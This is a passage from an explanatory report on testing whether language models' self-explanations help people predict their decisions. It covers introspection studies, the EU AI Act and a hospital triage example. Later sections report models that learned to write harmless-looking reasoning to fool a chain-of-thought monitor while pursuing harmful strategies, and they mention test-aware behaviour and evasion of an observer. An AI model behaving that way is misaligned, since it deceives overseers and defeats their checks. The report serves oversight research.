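Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The predictors came from neither family. In all five families, a model's own explanations gave better predictions than the replacements.

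| Explained models | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The differences are statistically clear but small. Predictors were wrong about 28% of the time without explanations, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG is about 0.5 to 1.2 points of accuracy. The other models' explanations gave 88 to 95% of the benefit. Some of the advantage may come from models seeing their own chains of thought, though the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, also had an advantage.

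The CHIVE researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples of how edits had affected Qwen, then had both models predict the effects of new edits on Qwen. Llama did as well as Qwen. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama's behavior, Qwen did as well as Llama.

These results are compatible because the outside model in the first test knew only one question and one answer, while in the second it had studied thousands of examples of the other model's behavior. A model may well start with some information about its own habits that an outsider can learn from enough examples. The first test also scored written explanations of decisions about tabular data, while the second scored yes-or-no predictions about odd behavior in open conversations. Training an outside model on the answers in Mayne's datasets and then repeating the exchange of explanations could settle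 much of the dispute.

Even if a model predicts its own behavior better than other models can, this does not show that it observes its own reasoning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the argument that models predict similar models best, and that every model is most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses another objection, that a model could work out what it would answer and base its prediction on that.

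Other studies are divided on whether models explain themselves better than other models can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learned to explain themselves better than other models, even more capable ones, learned to explain them. It also found that explainers did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found no consistent advantage for models explaining themselves, and concluded that the explainer's general ability mattered at least as much. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models' behavior from their behavioral records better than those models did from the same records (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19, respectively).

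The largest reported advantage comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, partly using CHIVE's method, to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the observer scored 0.907 at telling misconduct such as flattery and cheating from innocent behavior. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

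That gap overstates the case for privileged access. A more capable outside model that read the transcripts without this training scored 0.828. The two trained outside models scored much lower, so the training may have suited them badly. The observer still beat the best outside model by 0.08, which is substantial. Whether or not models have privileged access, the training had a practical benefit. It made the assistant's answers to direct questions about its conduct more reliable, raising their score from 0.776 to 0.892.

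### Training on the test

Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training incentive. This would probably raise NSG, but a high score would then be weaker evidence that the explanations inform an overseer. A model that was never trained on the score can hardly do well unless its explanations are useful. A trained model may score well in other ways, such as by using wording that suits one particular predictor or giving explanations that cover only the kinds of input that earned rewards. It may also become easier to predict without explaining itself any better, as happened with the legal questions.

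Hase and Potts give an example of how a score can hide such differences. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same reward but no rewritten reasoning. Both could reach a G-mean of 78%, though reinforcement learning took over ten hours instead of two. On cues not included in training, their method scored 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. An overseer who saw only the first score would have thought the two models explained themselves equally well.

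In their main experiments, Hase and Potts appear to have used the same model as the predictor both to set the rewards and to measure the improvement, so some of the gain could be specific to that predictor, even on new inputs. Pres and colleagues avoided this problem by using Gemini as a different predictor. None of these training studies used people as predictors, so it is unknown whether the trained explanations would help a human overseer.

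Even a reserved set of inputs becomes a less reliable test if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose the explanations from 20 versions of a model all lead to correct predictions 80% of the time, and a developer tests each version on 400 inputs. Each score has a standard error of 2 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 84% on average through luck, but the version that earned it will still average 80% on new inputs.

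Further training can also make an earlier result out of date by changing the behavior that the explanations describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) varied how often the explanations used as training targets agreed with a model's current behavior. The model's explanations kept up with its changing behavior when at least 70% of the targets agreed, but became inaccurate at 60% or below. The CHIVE researchers penalized changes in their model's ordinary responses, which kept its behavior nearly constant but didn't improve the predictions.

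Using explanations to train the behavior itself carries a further risk. The researchers who built the observer advise against rewarding or punishing the assistant based on the observer's reports, since the assistant could learn to evade it. An overseer who relies on trained explanations therefore needs inputs and predictors that the developer has kept out of training, and new ones whenever the model changes.

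## Requiring proof of predictive value before an explanation counts as evidence

Regulators and buyers such as hospitals could refuse to accept explanations as evidence of how a model behaves until tests on fresh inputs show that such explanations improve people's predictions of the model. If a company cites explanations to support a safety or compliance claim, the tests would have to cover the same inputs as the claim. Companies could still show users explanations that haven't met this standard.

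For example, a lender might tell a regulator that its model ignores applicants' sex and attach a hundred explanations that mention only income and debt. The regulator would first ask whether people who have read such explanations predict the model's decisions on other applications better than people who haven't. Those applications would have to include pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex.

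Nobody can test every explanation a model will write, so testers would have to test a sample. The result would then hold for one version of the model, one kind of input and one kind of reader.

In symbols, let $D$ be the set of inputs the claim covers. Let $A_{\text{with}}(D)$ and $A_{\text{without}}(D)$ be the accuracy of people's predictions on those inputs with and without explanations, and let $S(D)$ be the share of predictions that the explanations turn from right to wrong. The explanations count as evidence only if

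$$A_{\text{with}}(D) - A_{\text{without}}(D) \ge g \quad \text{and} \quad S(D) \le c$$

The regulator or buyer chooses the minimum gain $g$ and the cap $c$ before the test. The cap is necessary because explanations with the same average gain can spoil different numbers of predictions.

Passing this test does not prove the lender's claim. If a model explained that it had rejected an applicant because she was a woman, people could use that explanation to predict its decisions very well, but the claim would be false. The regulator would therefore first check whether the explanations are informative, then examine their content.

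### What researchers have proposed

Several research groups have argued for parts of this rule, but none proposes all of it. Mayne and colleagues come closest, because they measure predictive value directly. They offer NSG as a measurement for developers who, in their view, have few ways to test whether explanations are faithful, but they set no score below which an explanation should stop counting as evidence. They conclude that self-explanations are imperfect but too informative to discard.

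In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue against treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation of a model without additional verification. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought presented the chains as a way to interpret the model. The figure was 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems.

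Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is sound, its steps influence the answer, and it discloses everything relevant that influenced the answer. They connect the last condition to prediction, since people can use a complete account to predict what the model will do. The verification methods they recommend mostly test whether the steps influenced the answer. The simplest is to delete or reword a step and see whether the answer changes. Researchers could also train a second model to detect reasoning that had no influence, or alter the original model's internal activity associated with a step.

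A chain of thought can pass such tests and still mislead people who use it for prediction. Suppose a medical model's reasoning mentions a patient's weight loss, and the model changes its decision when someone deletes that sentence. The weight loss mattered, but other things the model didn't mention may have mattered too, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning can also fail such a test and still help people predict the model's answers. In one of their examples, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. A reader who believed the deleted step would still predict the model's answers to similar questions correctly.

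Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute some of the evidence for this position. Many studies plant a hint in the prompt and call the chain of thought unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the model didn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava regard such a chain of thought as incomplete, because any short text must omit much of the model's computation. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful chains counted as faithful by other measures.

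An overseer can apply a predictive test without settling this dispute. If an omission leads readers to wrong predictions on the inputs that matter, it counts against the explanations, whether one calls them unfaithful or incomplete. Otherwise, the overseer can ignore the omission.

Levy and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their finding that readers could rarely tell which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. They want reasoning text to be "investigated, not taken at face value", and they call for new methods but don't specify a test. Someone could follow their advice by deleting sentences, as they did, without measuring how well anyone predicts the model's answers.

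Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh. For example, a medical model would present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Yet they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". These positions seem to conflict, because a doctor can check a statement about a blood test against the laboratory report whether or not the test result influenced the model.

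One way to reconcile them is to apply the warning only to explanations that people read as accounts of the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest that developers and regulators could use self-explanations to audit and debug automated decisions, where a false account could lead someone to fix the wrong thing. They don't ask for a predictive test, and in a footnote they set simulatability aside because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. But they recommend experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, which have the same design as a predictive test and measure a different outcome.

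### What laws and standards ask for

Three articles of the European Union's AI Act deal with explanations or with people's understanding of AI systems, but none requires an explanation to have predictive value.

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must also describe, where applicable, what information the system can provide to help explain its output. The article doesn't require providers to show that reading those explanations helps people predict the system's behavior.

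Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer, though it doesn't prescribe a predictive test. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Someone who expects a system to be right where it is usually wrong arguably doesn't understand its limitations, so a provider could use a predictive test as evidence of compliance.

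Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organization uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It concerns one past decision, and the article doesn't require it to be a reliable guide to what would succeed next time, though a rejected applicant may well use it that way.

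Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

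*The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. Article 86 was not postponed, so it took effect then. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear how much the right in Article 86 covers before that.

The delay leaves time to add a predictive test without changing the Act. Late technical standards were one official reason for it, and the European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Either the standards or the guidelines could describe how a provider can show that its explanations help overseers. Such a test would also show whether staff know enough to use the explanations. The amended Act no longer covers this well. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organizations must now support their staff's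 AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in 2021. Under its principle of explanation accuracy, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. This is close to faithfulness, and a model's raw weights would satisfy it. Under a separate principle, the intended audience should be able to understand the explanation, which would exclude the weights. But a company can follow both principles without measuring whether its explanations improve anyone's predictions.

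### What developers report

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. In the October 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues quote this sentence as evidence of a gap that NSG could fill.

They also explain the gap. The usual tests depend on planted hints, which sway newer models less easily. These tests used to produce many explanations to examine. Barez and colleagues cite 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. But if a hint changes only 5 answers in 1,000, a developer has only 5 explanations to examine. A predictive test on ordinary inputs avoids this problem, because even a very capable model should change its answer when the relevant facts change.

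Anthropic's sentence describes one company's position in October 2025 and is not evidence of what developers report now. But developers could clearly report predictive value, since Mayne and colleagues measured it from outside for commercial models from three companies.

A single NSG figure in a system card would be of little use to a hospital or a lender, because the same model's explanations can improve predictions on one subject and worsen them on another. For each subject, a buyer would need to know which inputs the developer used, who made the predictions, how accurate the predictions were with and without explanations, and how many correct predictions the explanations made wrong.

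### A test for a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI assistant that reads family doctors' letters about patients with a persistent cough and marks each letter "urgent" or "routine". Under the hospital's referral rule, patients aged 40 or over get an urgent chest X-ray if they have ever smoked or have lost weight without trying. The vendor says the assistant follows this rule and submits 500 of the assistant's explanations, all of which apply the rule correctly.

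The hospital first has to make the claim precise, because "the assistant follows our rule" could refer to any patient anywhere. A testable version is that, for letters from the hospital's usual practices about adults with a persistent cough, the assistant marks a patient urgent exactly when the rule requires it. This version determines which letters belong in the test and excludes those about children or chest pain.

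Next, the testers assemble nearby cases by drawing letters at random from the past year and pairing each with another that differs in one or two facts, such as the patient's age or smoking history. Some pairs should differ in a fact the rule doesn't mention, such as the patient's sex. Smoking and weight loss may often occur together in real letters, so the testers edit some letters to separate the two and ask a doctor to confirm that the edited letters are realistic.

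Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can give different answers on different runs and react to details as small as a comma. The testers therefore run the assistant several times on each letter and on light rewordings of it, and use its most common answer. If the answers to a letter vary a lot, the testers report this separately.

The predictors are 40 nurses who would work with the assistant, and all of them know the referral rule. Each nurse reads a letter and the assistant's decision, then predicts its decision on the nearby letter. Each nurse then considers the same pair again, half of them with the assistant's explanation and half without it. The group without the explanation provides the comparison that Hong and Roth's study lacked.

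The hospital sets its thresholds in advance. The explanations must raise accuracy by at least 3 percentage points more than a second look alone does, and they may spoil at most 2 more predictions in every 100. The whole 95% confidence interval has to meet each threshold, so the vendor bears the risk of an unclear result. With 50 pairs for each nurse, each group makes 1,000 predictions. Suppose these are the results:

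| | Second look only | Second look with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 720 | 720 |
| Corrected at second look | 30 | 150 |
| Spoiled at second look | 20 | 60 |
| Right in the end | 730 | 810 |

The explanations raised accuracy from 73% to 81%, an NSG of 30%, which is similar to the scores of leading commercial models. If the predictions are independent, the confidence interval for the gain is

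$$0.08 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{1000} + \frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{1000}}$$

or about 4.3 to 11.7 points. The assistant passes the first threshold. The interval for the additional spoiled predictions is

$$0.04 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{1000} + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}}$$

or about 2.3 to 5.7 points. Even the low end is above the cap of 2, so the explanations fail. (Each nurse made 50 predictions, so they aren't really independent and the true intervals are wider. The gain would still pass if its margin of error were a third larger, and a wider interval can't rescue the vendor on the cap.)

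The reason for the failure appears when the hospital sorts the predictions of nurses who saw explanations by the fact that differed between the two letters:

| Fact that differed | Predictions | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking history | 400 | 280 | 80 | 8 | 352 |
| Age | 300 | 216 | 48 | 6 | 258 |
| Weight loss | 200 | 144 | 12 | 40 | 116 |
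| Something outside the rule | 100 | 80 | 10 | 6 | 84 |

Where weight loss differed, the explanations lowered accuracy from 72% to 58%. Suppose the assistant had marked a 58-year-old smoker urgent and explained that smoking and weight loss are each sufficient. The nearby letter described a patient of the same age who had lost weight but never smoked. Many nurses at first suspected, correctly, that the assistant relied mainly on smoking and would mark this patient routine. After they read the explanation, they expected the assistant to mark the patient urgent.

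This is the worst kind of mistake for the hospital, because the rule requires an urgent X-ray for that patient, and a nurse who trusts the explanation is unlikely to check.

The vendor could now correct the assistant or narrow its claim to letters about smokers. Either way, the hospital would have to test again with new letters. If the hospital just dropped the other letters and reused the results for smokers, any vendor could pass by choosing its claim after seeing where it had done well.

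### Why not simply run the model?

To score the nurses' predictions, the hospital needs the assistant's actual decisions on the nearby letters. It could therefore compare those decisions with the referral rule without involving the nurses. That comparison would have revealed the problem with weight loss.

When an organization can test a claim this way, it should. The hospital then doesn't need the explanations as evidence, and the proposal mainly stops the vendor from offering them in place of the runs.

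The nurses' test still shows what people who read the explanations will expect from the assistant, which the runs don't show. Once the assistant is in use, nurses will see letters that nobody has tested, and they won't have time to try several variations of each. If the explanations mislead them, they will check the wrong letters, even if an engineer elsewhere in the hospital knows about the flaw.

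Some people also can't run the model. A patient who asks why a referral was refused usually receives only an explanation, and an outside investigator may too. They need to know whether explanations from this assistant have led other readers to correct predictions.

### Rare failures and models that mislead

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG measures average performance and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Capping spoiled predictions and reporting results separately for each group reduce this problem but can't remove it. If explanations spoil none of 300 predictions in some group, the true rate could still be almost 1%, or nearly 100 misleading explanations among 10,000 such letters a year.

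A predictive test can therefore support a claim about what an assistant usually does, but not a claim that it never makes a certain mistake. To rule out that mistake, the hospital needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. For example, an ordinary program could mark as urgent every patient over 40 with a recorded history of smoking, whatever the assistant decides.

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test. Mayne and colleagues saw signs of this only rarely, but warn that it could distort future evaluations. The hospital can make a test harder to recognize by using real letters from its daily work. Nurses would predict the assistant's decisions on some of each week's letters before seeing the answers. The assistant would process those letters as usual, so nothing would mark them as a test. The weekly predictions would also show whether an update had made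 the explanations less useful.

Testing on real work helps less against a model that has a reason to mislead people. Barez and colleagues describe research in which models' rewards depended partly on a monitor that read their chains of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies. A predictive test would expose this if the harmful behavior occurred on the tested inputs, because readers of the reasoning would have predicted harmless behavior. It would miss a model that departs from its explanations only in some rare situation.

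Mayne and colleagues write that it is an important unanswered question how well explanations from cooperative models predict those from models that try to hide their reasoning. Until researchers know more, a developer shouldn't use a good result on triage letters or loan applications as evidence that its model has nothing to hide.

### The cost of human testing

Chen and colleagues found human predictions expensive to collect and tested whether language models could replace their annotators. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On StrategyQA, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 compared with 0.50). On the task of choosing between two replies, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.30 compared with 0.27). The older GPT-3 scored 0.34 and 0.06 on the two tasks, respectively.

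These results support using models, but they come from annotators who had passed an exam and followed detailed instructions about what an explanation implies. A busy nurse judges more loosely. Hong and Roth's model judges agreed with ordinary participants only slightly more often than chance, so a hospital can't assume that a model's predictions will resemble its nurses'.

Human tests can also be cheaper than they sound. Levy and colleagues paid 80 people £11 an hour for about an hour's work, plus bonuses for the better performers. The 4,000 answers cost roughly £1,000 before the recruitment platform's fees. In the triage example, 40 nurses each make 100 short judgments. If each judgment takes a minute and a nurse's time costs £40 an hour, the test costs about £2,700 in nurses' time.

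The hospital would need more predictions to give a good assistant a reasonable chance of passing. Suppose the share of predictions spoiled is really only half a percentage point higher with explanations than with a second look, well below the cap of 2 points. To have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is below the cap, the vendor would need about 1,500 predictions in each group, which would take a total of 60 nurses and cost around £4,000. Reliable results for each kind of letter would take several times as many predictions.

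This is affordable for a large hospital, but less so if the vendor updates the assistant every month. The hospital could first use language models as predictors, which would catch some versions with clearly bad explanations, and involve nurses only for versions it intends to use. Several hospitals could also share the cost of a test if their letters and patients are similar. They would have to hide the test letters from the vendor, who could otherwise train the assistant on them.

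A company can also avoid the expense by not using explanations as evidence. The lender could support its claim about sex with paired tests alone, which need no human predictors.

### Explanations that serve other purposes

Some people use a model's explanations for purposes other than predicting the model. Barez and colleagues describe the view that a chain of thought can be useful without being faithful. In their example, a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. The doctor can still use the textbook argument to check the diagnosis. Herrewijnen and colleagues add other uses, such as putting a technical explanation into plain language or presenting several sides of a question to a group making a decision.

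The proposal doesn't restrict any of these uses. When a doctor uses an explanation to check a diagnosis, the evidence is the patient's symptoms and test results. The explanation needs to be correct about medicine, however well or badly it predicts the model's behavior.

In practice, people don't keep these uses fully separate. A doctor who has checked 20 textbook explanations and found them all correct may come to believe that the model reasons from the textbook, and then rely on it for an unusual patient who resembles nobody in the training data. A model that copies from similar cases is most likely to fail on such a patient. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that such explanations can encourage too much trust and hide a model's biases.

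Having models give arguments and leave decisions to people, as suggested, would reduce this risk because the doctor would have no model decision to explain. It wouldn't eliminate the risk, since the model would still select the evidence it presents. A doctor who expects the model to list every serious possibility is also making a prediction, which the hospital could test.

An explanation can help people predict what a system will do and still mislead them about why it fails. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classes it as a static sign, while the car's stated reasoning is that there are no obstacles ahead. Someone who read this would correctly predict that the car won't brake. But an engineer would look for a fault in how the car detects objects, when the problem is how it classifies them. If a developer uses an explanation to show that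 it has found and repaired the cause of a failure, it needs evidence from inside the system as well as accurate predictions.
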